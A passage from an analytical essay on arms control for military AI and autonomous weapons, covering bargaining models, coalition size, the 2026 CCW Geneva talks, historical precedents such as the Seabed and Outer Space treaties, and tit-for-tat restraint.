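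Trachtenberg is more persuasive about limits that would decide the dispute. If China wants the ability to take Taiwan and the United States wants to prevent that, no ratio of forces around the island satisfies both, just as no ratio satisfied both navies in 1921. The Washington treaty overcame this problem by adding another issue to the bargain, and it lasted while Japan's leaders preferred cooperation to conquest. His argument fits Japan quite well in 1936 but badly in 1922, which suggests he is wrong to treat a rival's aims as fixed.

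### Who is ahead in military AI

As of late 2026, the United States leads in most of what outsiders can measure. American companies have the strongest public models, with the best Chinese models some months behind. They also design most of the best AI chips, but this lead is less secure because factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Nobody has a comparable ranking for military adoption, because armed forces hide what they use. A strong commercial model adds nothing to an army until the army has connected it to its sensors, trained its officers to use it and found out when it fails. China might therefore be behind in models but level or ahead in some military uses.

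China would therefore see a cap on computing power at current levels much as Katō Kanji saw the 5:5:3 naval ratio, while Washington would see an equal cap as giving away its lead. Naval negotiators could measure battleships in tons. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, but better software can get more out of the same chips, so a fair ratio might not stay fair for long.

One might expect uncertainty about the ranking to make agreement harder, but it depends on which way the two governments err. Suppose they are competing for something worth 10, and a race would cost each of them 1. Let a and b be each government's own estimate of the chance that it will win. Racing then looks worth 10a − 1 to one and 10b − 1 to the other, and some division of the 10 satisfies both only if

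a + b ≤ 1.2

If each government puts its chances at 0.5, the sum is 1 and they can split the stake equally. If both agree that the leader has a 0.7 chance and the follower 0.3, the sum is still 1 and they can agree on an unequal split. But if each thinks its own chance is 0.7, the sum is 1.4 and no division works. Uncertainty therefore doesn't prevent a deal if both governments estimate their chances modestly, but it does if each assumes that what it doesn't know is in its favor. This is a danger with AI because Americans can point to their models and chips, while the Chinese can point to how fast they have been catching up.

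Rules about behaviour, such as the Trump–Xi pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, avoid part of this problem because they don't set a ratio between the two sides. They can still hurt one side more, since an army that expects jamming has more to lose by waiting for an operator's approval.

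## How many states must agree

The United States and China could agree on a limit, but other states also build drones and write targeting software. How many of them must join depends on what one counts. Many states may be able to build a weapon, while only a few need to hold back for the others to gain from restraint. The number that can block a draft agreement depends on the negotiating forum's rules.

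| | Could build it | Must hold back for the limit to be worth having | Could block the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | About five navies | The United States, Britain and Japan | The five powers that signed |
| Missile defences, 1972 | In practice, the two superpowers | Both | Both |
| Software that can launch nuclear weapons without a human order | Nine nuclear-armed states | Probably the United States, Russia and China | Only the states in the room, if a few of them deal directly |
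| Drones that find and attack people | Dozens of states and some armed groups | Depends on who fears whom | All 128 parties, in the Geneva talks |

A large majority at the UN can leave out the states that a rule is meant to bind. In its 2025 session the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, which is a rule only nuclear-armed states can keep or break. Britain and the United States voted against it and 44 states abstained, according to the United Nations. Both governments had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, so their votes don't show that they want to automate launches.

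### The smallest coalition that gains

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups often fail to get things that all their members want. If everyone benefits from restraint, including those who don't practise it, each member would rather leave it to the others. In a large group, one member's contribution also makes little visible difference. Small groups do better, especially if one member gains so much that it would provide the shared benefit even if no one else helped.

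Schelling asked how small a group could be and still come out ahead when its members hold back and everyone else carries on. His 1973 article on the problem, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, treats it as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose holding back costs a state c, and each other state's restraint is worth b to it. A coalition of m states then gains if

b(m − 1) > c

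Suppose each member of an agreement gives every other state a benefit of b = 1 and loses c = 4.5 by complying. The minimum viable coalition then has six members. Each member gets 5 from the other five, for a net gain of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. A state outside the agreement gets 6, because it benefits from all six members and gives up nothing.

A coalition of six needs every member. If one leaves, the remaining five get 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 each, so they have good reason to give up too, and the state that left soon loses its free ride. If one of twenty leaves, the other nineteen still get 13.5 each. They would hurt themselves by giving up, so they can't convincingly threaten to do it. A large coalition may therefore lose members until it is close to the minimum. A coalition of six is also fragile, because its members gain little from it. In the repeated game, with T = 5, R = 0.5 and P = 0, each of the six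 needs a δ of at least 0.9 to stay.

Schelling's model treats all states alike, which is its main weakness for arms control. Suppose China's restraint is worth 5 to the United States, Russia's 1.5, and that of each of the other 125 parties to the Geneva talks 0.02. If the United States loses 4.5 by holding back, it gains from a deal with China alone. A deal with everybody except China would be worth only 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, leaving the United States worse off. The figures are invented, but they show why it can matter more which states join than how many. Ukraine would value the same states' restraint very differently.

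### What happens as the number grows

Suppose each needed state has a 0.95 chance of complying throughout a treaty's first ten years. If the states decide independently, the chance that n of them all comply is 0.95ⁿ, which falls quickly. But states watch each other, and once we drop the assumption of independence, the same 0.95 is compatible with a wide range of results:

| States needed | All comply, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
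|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.95 |

The highest figure applies if all the states comply or cheat together. Something like this happened when Poland, Finland and the Baltic states left the landmine ban over the same threat. Breaches also cluster because one state's cheating gives its rivals a reason to cheat. If each state's chance of complying stays at 0.95, clustering makes it more likely that they all comply, but it also makes any failure much larger.

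Free riding works in the other direction, since a thirtieth state may find cheating more tempting once twenty-nine others have disarmed. The 0.95 also probably doesn't stay at 0.95 as a treaty grows, because each state has more partners to doubt and watch. So 0.21 is a poor forecast for thirty states, but it shows why a treaty isn't necessarily safe just because each member looks reliable.

A treaty that can survive a few breaches is much more likely to hold. If thirty states comply independently but the treaty needs only twenty-eight of them to comply, its chance of holding rises from 0.21 to 0.81. Whether a treaty can survive two violators depends on the weapon. The other members could tolerate two armies with illegal sentry guns, but not two with a reliable way to find missile submarines.

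### Who can build military AI

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on the money and organisational capacity needed to adopt it. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology is purely military or has a commercial market. Organisational capacity means how far an armed force must change its training, careers and habits to use the innovation, and how ready it is to change them.

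Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation, so few navies have operated them well. Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet the Provisional IRA never adopted it. Horowitz argues that this is because older groups find it hard to change their established methods. Whether a state or group can afford a weapon is therefore a poor guide to whether it will use it.

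Small drones are cheap, and using them in their simplest form takes little organisation. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from quadcopters of the kind sold to hobbyists. But an army that uses drones by the hundred thousand needs pilots, repair shops, protection against jamming, and a way to get reports from the front to the people who change the design.

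The motors, cameras, batteries and processors in these drones mostly come from consumer industries, so a government can't easily keep them from its rivals. But far fewer states make the parts than can assemble a drone, and China dominates the production of several parts. A few states might therefore be enough to limit supply, if they wanted to, although smugglers and new factories would weaken the limit over time.

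Downloadable AI models are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them. YOLO, a fast program for recognising objects in video, is free to download. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, announced in 2020 that he had stopped research on computer vision, partly because of its military uses, but other people kept improving the software. A downloaded model saves an army most of the cost of training one, but somebody still has to adapt it to thermal cameras and camouflaged vehicles and measure its error rate.

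The most dangerous military AI is probably much less widely available than the simplest. These are rough judgements using Horowitz's two requirements:

| Use | Money | Organisation | Who could field it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that steers itself to a person or vehicle | Low | Low | Most states, and some armed groups |
| Large numbers of drones that divide up targets among themselves | Moderate | High | Perhaps a few dozen states |
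| Software that combines satellites, radar and intercepted messages to direct a campaign | High | Very high | A handful of states |
| Systems that track missile submarines or advise on nuclear use | Very high | Very high | Two or three states for submarines, nine at most for nuclear advice |

This makes a deal among great powers look more achievable than the usual talk of AI spreading everywhere would imply, though how much it helps depends on which risk one fears. The drone at the top of the table is unlikely to start a nuclear war, but it could kill a great many people, and no small group of governments can stop others from building it.

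The gap may also narrow. Falling prices would lower the financial barrier, and AI might lower the organisational one. If software can plan supplies, maintain equipment and train operators, an army could acquire some of the organisational skill that used to take decades to build. Nobody yet knows how much AI will help, since the hardest part of Horowitz's second requirement is often getting senior officers to accept the change.

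### The rule of consensus in Geneva

The CCW, the 1980 weapons convention under which the Geneva talks take place, lets states add protocols about particular weapons. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its most recent protocol, on clearing up explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

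The rule applies at every stage, from the agenda to the final text. Even if each party were 99 percent likely to accept a given proposal, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be only 28 percent if they decided independently. In practice, they don't decide independently. Small states rarely want to block a proposal alone, so the vetoes that matter come from governments that can bear the embarrassment.

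The voting record at the UN shows who these governments are. The roll call for 2023 appears in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), and Løvold lists the opponents in the committee vote of 29 October 2026:

| | 2023 committee vote | 2026 committee vote | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Prefers open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines |
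| Russia | Against | Against | Prefers open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines |
| China | Abstained | Did not vote against | Said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them |
| India | Against | Did not vote against | Has called a binding treaty premature |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Has argued that existing law is enough |

The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus and North Korea were the other opponents. The resolution won seven more votes in favour than the previous year's weaker text, which Stop Killer Robots had criticised for not calling for negotiations.

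The full Assembly votes again after the committee, usually with more states present, so its totals aren't directly comparable. It passed the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The most important change since 2024 is the American shift, which extends beyond autonomous weapons. The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed its successor in 2025, which passed by 167 to 5. The American delegation called the 2025 text a step on the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Because this is an objection to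 the UN's role, better wording about weapons won't resolve it.

Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots' monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, counts 130 states that have at some point backed a binding instrument in general. By early September, only 76 had said they would negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and 70 of those were parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but a much smaller one than the UN votes suggest.

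Opposition is also stronger among the governments that participate most. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 states that spoke most often at the expert group's March session. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Speaking often is an imperfect sign of military importance, since Austria and Panama were also on the list. But the split suggests that many of the 163 votes came from governments that would give up little under a treaty.

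### The November 2026 review conference

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement on the expert group's report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The parties then had to decide at their review conference, from 16 to 20 November, whether to begin those talks.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban.

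Russia used its veto before anyone had discussed a treaty. On the first day it blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from conversations in the corridors. By his telling, the mandate changed as follows:

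| When | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in square brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
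| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. This may have been true, but saying so also gives a delegate leverage in a consensus forum, where the other states must either give way or leave without an agreement. The treaty's supporters gave up on making it legally binding before Russia made any concession that Løvold mentions.

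The final mandate runs to 2028 and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed it. They argue that all 128 parties, including the United States and Russia, have now agreed to draft an instrument. But the same parties must also agree on the text, and a government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 has no obvious reason to accept a ban in 2028.

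The consensus rule explains why the Geneva talks have produced no treaty text, but not why the most powerful armies don't want to be bound. Without the rule, the talks might have produced a treaty, but Russia could have declined to join.

### A treaty without the major powers, or a weaker text with them

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate outside the CCW, and some want to. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere." Sympathetic governments negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions this way, at conferences they organised after they were disappointed with the CCW.

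States can also get around a veto by going to the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China, Russia and India abstained. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have stayed out. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

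A treaty can affect states outside it by making a weapon embarrassing or hard to buy. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. But the United States kept its stockpile, and in 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells, it began sending cluster munitions there. The stigma had some effect on production but much less on what the government did with its stockpile.

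The alternative is a text weak enough for the major powers to sign. Cluster munitions are again the best comparison. After more than a hundred states had signed the complete ban, the United States and other large holders pressed for a CCW protocol that would have outlawed only munitions made before 1980, which made up a large part of the American stockpile. Many supporters of the complete ban refused because they feared the protocol would make newer cluster munitions respectable, and the talks collapsed in 2011. Their refusal protected the stigma against cluster munitions, but it gave up a limit on the states with the most weapons. This was at least questionable, given how many old and unreliable bomblets the protocol would have removed from use.

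The value of a weak text depends on whether it forbids anything that a signatory would otherwise do. The 2011 protocol met that standard. Voluntary guidelines on autonomous weapons that restate existing law probably would not, even if the United States, Russia and China signed them. A rule against drones that hunt people might meet it with a hundred smaller members, because many of them could otherwise buy or assemble such drones. Members could also refuse to export these drones, but the states that feel most threatened would be the least likely to join.

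If only a few powers can field a system, a broad treaty without them would change very little. Those powers could make a deal among themselves without the permission of the other 125 parties.

Leaving Geneva could also reduce support for the treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, more than 100 states are pushing for new law. But the resolution that won 163 votes asked for negotiations inside the CCW, where any government could still block the result. Some governments that voted for it might not attend a conference where they could be outvoted.

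## Agreements made before a weapon exists

Several of the governments that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons already own weapons it might cover. States have sometimes avoided this problem by agreeing to a limit before anyone had the weapon. In May 1968 William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senior officials that "non-armament" was usually much easier to achieve than disarmament, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*.

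### Signing early or waiting

Early agreement is easier partly because no armed service relies on the weapon yet. Scharre and Lamberth add that nobody inside the government has an interest in defending it. There are also no stockpiles to destroy. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy large ones, and in 2022, 29 years after the treaty, they still hadn't quite finished.

The states also don't know who would win the race. Suppose each of two rivals would have to spend 2 units on a race, and the winner could then take something worth 10 units from the loser. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to lose 2 units by racing, so both prefer a ban. Once one is clearly ahead, it expects to gain 8 units from the race and will refuse a ban unless its rival can offer something worth at least that much.

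A state that refuses to sign a ban keeps the option of building the weapon, which is valuable when nobody knows what the weapon will do. *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (Ware, 1969) relays the US Joint Chiefs' objections to a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed. The Joint Chiefs admitted that the ban did not threaten current programmes. They mainly worried that it would put at risk programmes the United States might want in the future.

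A new weapon might even make both sides safer. Around 1960 many people wanted to ban satellites that carried nuclear bombs, but Schelling thought these satellites might discourage a surprise attack. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, quotes him blaming the public outcry on "intellectual laziness". In the example above, let g be the chance that the weapon turns out to help both sides, by 3 each. Signing now is worthwhile only if

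2(1 − g) > 3g

which means g must be below 0.4. If the states could first learn whether the weapon was dangerous, and only later who would win, they would do better to wait for the first answer and then sign. The best time for a ban is therefore after states understand a weapon but before they know who will have the better one. Unfortunately, tests and wars tend to answer both questions at once.

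Flexible terms can help states agree on limits before a weapon exists. Vaynman and Volpe note that some scholars see uncertainty about a technology as a reason to arm, while others reply that states can cooperate now and adjust the agreement later. But the right to leave a treaty that turns out to be a mistake also lets a state leave because it has pulled ahead in the technology.

### Antarctica, space and the seabed

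Between 1959 and 1971 the superpowers and many other states agreed to keep certain weapons out of three places:

| | Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Seabed Treaty (1971) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Military activity, nuclear explosions and dumping radioactive waste | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the moon or stationed elsewhere in space; military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the moon and other celestial bodies | Weapons of mass destruction fixed to the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and installations designed specifically to store, test or use them |
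| What it leaves free | Military personnel and equipment that support science; navigation rights on the high seas | Conventional weapons in orbit, missiles that pass through space, and most anti-satellite weapons | Submarines, conventional weapons and listening devices; a coastal state's own 12-mile zone |
| How states check | They may inspect any station or area at any time | They may visit installations on the moon after giving notice, but have no right to inspect satellites | They may observe without interfering, then consult, and finally go to the UN Security Council |

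The Antarctic Treaty has the strongest inspection rules. It covers the area south of 60° South, according to the text published by the United Nations. A clause quoted by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) opens all stations, installations and equipment there to inspection. The transparency-security trade-off was mild because a research station has few military secrets. FAS's *The Antarctic Treaty* recounts that the twelve original members had also just worked together on the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme.

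The Antarctic Treaty addressed a conflict that already existed. Britain, Argentina and Chile claimed overlapping territory, and in 1952 Argentine personnel fired over the heads of a British party. The treaty set these disputes aside by forbidding new or larger claims while it is in force.

The Outer Space Treaty banned a weapon that the American government had already mostly decided against. In the late 1950s two Air Force generals urged research on bombing from orbit, but the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, ordered them to drop it from their plans. Researchers kept studying the idea, but the United States never got past the design stage. A later deputy secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said that the country had no such programme and that starting one would encourage the Soviets to do the same, according to a document released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency. In 1963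 the American and Soviet governments declared that they would keep these weapons out of space, and the treaty later turned the declarations into law. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* explains that Washington accepted a 1963 UN resolution against such weapons without inspections because it thought it could track launches and objects in orbit well enough.

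The Soviet Union did want something close to the banned weapon. In November 1967, weeks after the treaty came into force, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviets were developing a fractional orbital bombardment system. It would put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full orbit, so that it could reach the United States from the south and avoid the warning radars. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* describes the argument that followed. McNamara decided that the tests were legal because there was no sign that they had carried warheads and the treaty was meant to stop states from keeping bombs in orbit in peacetime. Edward Welsh, an official on the president's space council, disagreed, arguing that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth.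 The Soviets deployed 18 launchers from 1968.

McNamara's reading also suited the United States, which was planning missile defences that would explode nuclear warheads in space and had a nuclear-armed rocket for attacking satellites. Both governments therefore kept the weapons they wanted, and states later failed to agree to ban anti-satellite weapons.

The seabed was even less attractive as a place for weapons. At the 1968 meeting, General Earle Wheeler listed the concepts the Pentagon was considering, including a machine called the Turtle that would crawl along the bottom and a scheme called Rocksite for missiles in tunnels. None was in the five-year programme. Another participant pointed out that only one small experimental submarine would soon be able to dive to 4,000 feet. It had cost $60 million, and a working weapons system would cost far more.

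A few weeks later, Nitze forwarded a list of points on which officials agreed and disagreed (*Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*, 1968). They agreed that the ban would affect no weapon in current or projected American plans, but the Defense Department would not rule out that the weapons it covered could become useful.

Uncertainty about which side would benefit can't explain the Seabed Treaty. Fixed seabed weapons would have suited the United States better, because it had less land than the Soviet Union and easier access to the oceans. The Joint Chiefs said this made a ban clearly advantageous to the Soviets. The United States signed anyway, probably because it expected to give up very little.

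In the seabed negotiations, both sides protected the military systems they used. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military activity on the seabed. According to FAS, the ban would have covered the fixed devices that listened for submarines. The United States refused. By September the Soviets had narrowed their draft to weapons of mass destruction and agreed to put on record that it did not affect submarines, according to Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*.

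The Seabed Treaty's checks were also weak. American officials expected to notice a large deployment but thought they might miss a small one. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, observed that the United States would face this problem with or without a treaty. The Joint Chiefs opposed a right to inspect because the United States had more equipment on the seabed than anyone else, while the Soviets had almost nothing worth inspecting. Under the final text, reproduced in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), a state that still has doubts after observing and consulting can normally inspect a suspicious object only if its owner agrees. These weak checks were tolerable because a few hidden weapons would have added little to already huge arsenals.

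### How much the treaties changed

As far as anyone knows, states have kept to all three bans. We can credit the treaties only if we can show that someone would otherwise have deployed the weapons, and there is little evidence of that for the seabed. Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea* said in 1969 that the proposed seabed treaty was hardly as important as the partial test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nothing in the American papers suggests otherwise.

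The case for the Outer Space Treaty is somewhat stronger, because it closed off an option that part of the American military wanted to keep. In October 1963 the Defense Department preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons", apparently to allow for nuclear anti-satellite systems in orbit. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records Nitze admitting that nobody had a clear idea why they needed this option. The Space Review reports that the Joint Chiefs wanted a loophole for orbiting missile defences, and that the treaty closed it by naming nuclear weapons.

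American planners also expected a treaty to bind them later. The Office of the Historian's 1963 report *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s* foresaw no orbital weapon that would transform the military balance. But it said that if one did appear, the government should consider deploying it unless a binding agreement prohibited it. A treaty would therefore have mattered most in a situation the planners thought unlikely.

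The best argument for banning weapons nobody wants may be that a small reduction in yearly risk adds up over decades. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that some government would decide to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and a treaty cut this to 1 percent, the chance of it happening within 50 years would fall from about 64 percent to about 39 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but a treaty that made no visible difference in its first year might still be worth having.

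Later events provide some evidence of whether such treaties restrain states or whether the states had little interest in acting anyway. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without extending the war to their overlapping claims in Antarctica, but neither had much to gain by fighting there. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. If Russia deployed it, the long period of restraint in orbit would look more like a lack of interest than obedience to the Outer Space Treaty.

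### When drafters guess wrong

Governments could agree to the three treaties without predicting how a weapon would work, because each treaty banned a broad class of weapons in a particular place. The declarations that governments made at The Hague in 1899 depended much more on prediction. They covered expanding bullets, projectiles dropped from balloons, and projectiles that spread poisonous gas. Only the rule on expanding bullets kept the weapon it covered off the battlefield.

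The balloon declaration was limited to five years because nobody knew what flying weapons would be able to do. It had lapsed by the time governments met again in 1907, four years after the first aeroplane flight. They renewed it, but France and Germany, among others, did not sign. The time limit had made the first declaration easier to accept, but it also let states reconsider just as the weapon was becoming useful. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the delegates failed to see how futile it would be to defend any town against air attack. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians.

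The flaw in the gas declaration was that it did not mention canisters. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French and British lines. Covering canisters would have removed Germany's legal excuse but probably would not have prevented the attack. Germany had already fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at British troops and 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians, both without effect.

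Scharre and Lamberth recommend that early bans describe what a weapon is for, because technical details go out of date. For example, an 1868 agreement banned explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams to keep exploding bullets out of soldiers' bodies. Armies now routinely violate the weight limit with tracer rounds and small grenades, but they still generally avoid bullets meant to explode inside a person.

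The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't prohibit lasers that dazzle people temporarily, or rangefinders and other military lasers that might blind someone by accident. Because the protocol defines the banned weapons by their purpose, the drafters didn't have to set a maximum power or wavelength, which engineers could soon have made obsolete.

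The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is more likely than the Seabed Treaty to have changed behaviour, because the weapon was much closer to use. A Chinese state company was already offering a portable laser that could injure eyes. Still, armies gave up only one use of a technology that they kept for many others, and dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily, served much of the same purpose. Because the ban depends on what a laser is designed to do, a state could also build a blinding laser and claim it was designed for something else.

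### Which uses of AI are still early enough

For many military uses of AI, the time for early agreement has passed:

| Use | Where it stands | Is early agreement still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically | In service since 1980 | No |
| Munitions that search for enemy radars | In service for decades | No |
| Software that recommends targets | In American service; Israel has reportedly used it in Gaza | No |
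| Drones that follow a target after an operator has chosen it | In use in Ukraine | No |
| Drones that find and attack people by themselves | Some reports of use, which are hard to confirm | Perhaps, but not for long |
| Systems that reliably track missile submarines | None known | Yes, but the likely leader may already be clear |
| Software that can launch nuclear weapons without a human order | None known | Yes |

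States can still limit the uses in the first four rows, but they would have to persuade armed forces to give up something they rely on. After years of war in Ukraine, that would be much harder than it would have been a decade ago.

Drones that find and attack people without an operator are the most urgent case. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish whether any had killed a person that way. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Since wreckage rarely shows whether a person or the software chose the target, states may not know when it is too late to reach an agreement before the weapon exists.

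The period before such a weapon exists may also be very short, because an update could be enough to turn a piloted drone into one. Scharre and Lamberth argue that exaggerated ideas about AI make governments reluctant to limit it now, and that by the time experience corrects those ideas, armies may already depend on it.

No state is known to have a system that can reliably find missile submarines, but the few states that could build one can already guess which of them would do so first. The system would also offer a much larger advantage than anything on the seabed did in 1971, so the state that expected to build it first would have the same reason to refuse an agreement as the leader in the earlier example.

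Software that could launch nuclear weapons without a human order looks more like bombs in orbit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack had killed its leaders, but it reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker. No nuclear-armed government has said it wants to remove people altogether. A ban would probably change little at first, and outsiders could not check compliance by observation. But it would make it harder for a later government to remove people from the decision, perhaps out of fear that a rival's faster weapons would leave no time for a human to decide.

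For drones that hunt people, the blinding laser protocol is a closer precedent than the treaties that keep weapons out of particular places. States already had many military lasers in 1995, and the protocol banned only those designed to blind people permanently. A similar rule could let armies keep their drones but ban any designed to search for people and attack them without an operator's decision. States would be more likely to accept it if armies had a substitute, as dazzlers were for blinding lasers. One candidate is a drone that its operator steers through a long optical fibre, which both sides in Ukraine use because an enemy can't jam it. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so armies would still lose some capability by accepting the ban.

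## Restraint without a negotiated treaty

A government can stop testing or building a weapon without a treaty. Its restraint is unilateral if it holds back for its own reasons, whatever its rival does. Restraint is reciprocal if each side holds back on the condition that the other does too. A tacit agreement is reciprocal restraint that nobody has put into words. Scharre and Lamberth count tacit agreements as arms control but think they are rare. In the Korean War, for example, American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China, and communist aircraft did not attack the ports and airfields in South Korea and Japan that American forces depended on, though neither side had proposed this as a rule.

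Two states that are both holding back look the same from the outside in all three cases until one of them stops. If the other continues to hold back, its restraint was unilateral.

### Small steps and tit for tat

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood asked how rival states can stop arming when they don't trust each other enough to negotiate. He proposed that one of them announce a small concession in advance, explain that it is meant to reduce tension, and invite a reply without demanding a particular one. That state then makes the concession on schedule, in a form the rival can check. If the rival doesn't reply, the state tries a few more small steps. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be bigger, and if the rival takes advantage, the state resists. It keeps its nuclear forces throughout, so no single step can leave it defenceless.

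The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why Osgood wanted the first state to persist. If both states are arming and each copies the other's last move, each gets 1 every round indefinitely under the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). If one holds back for a single round and then returns to copying, the two alternate, each arming while the other holds back. If it holds back for two rounds, the rival copies its restraint in the second, and both hold back from then on. The first state gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round, then 3 instead of 1 in every later round. If S were −10, it would lose 11 in the first round relative to continued arming, and few governments would risk that.

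The copying rule is called tit for tat if it starts by cooperating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which describes two computer tournaments with these same payoffs. Tit for tat was the simplest of the 14 programs that game theorists submitted to the first, and it won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore the opponent it is playing, because it never cheats first, but it had the highest total score because it did well with programs willing to cooperate and quickly stopped cooperating with the rest. It would not have won in a field mostly of programs that always cheat.

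Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If B mistakes a harmless exercise by A for a violation, B arms in the next round, A copies that a round later, and they take turns punishing each other, which gives each an average of 2.5 instead of 3. A second mistake may restore mutual restraint or lead both to arm continuously. If states can mistake arming for restraint as well as the reverse, two tit-for-tat players will both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds in the long run and average 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

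Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misreading each move, and tit for tat still came first, so the retaliation that misreadings set off takes time to build up. He suggested hitting back slightly less hard than the other side did. Another remedy is to ignore some apparent breaches. If both states overlook one in four, a misreading leads on average to three acts of retaliation instead of an endless series. A rival gains nothing by exploiting this much forgiveness if it cares almost as much about the next round as about the current one. Cheating once and then accepting the punishment brings it an average of 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.75 points over two rounds, and cooperating in both brings 6. If the other side overlooked more than one in three, cheating could bring more points than cooperating.

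### Four American initiatives

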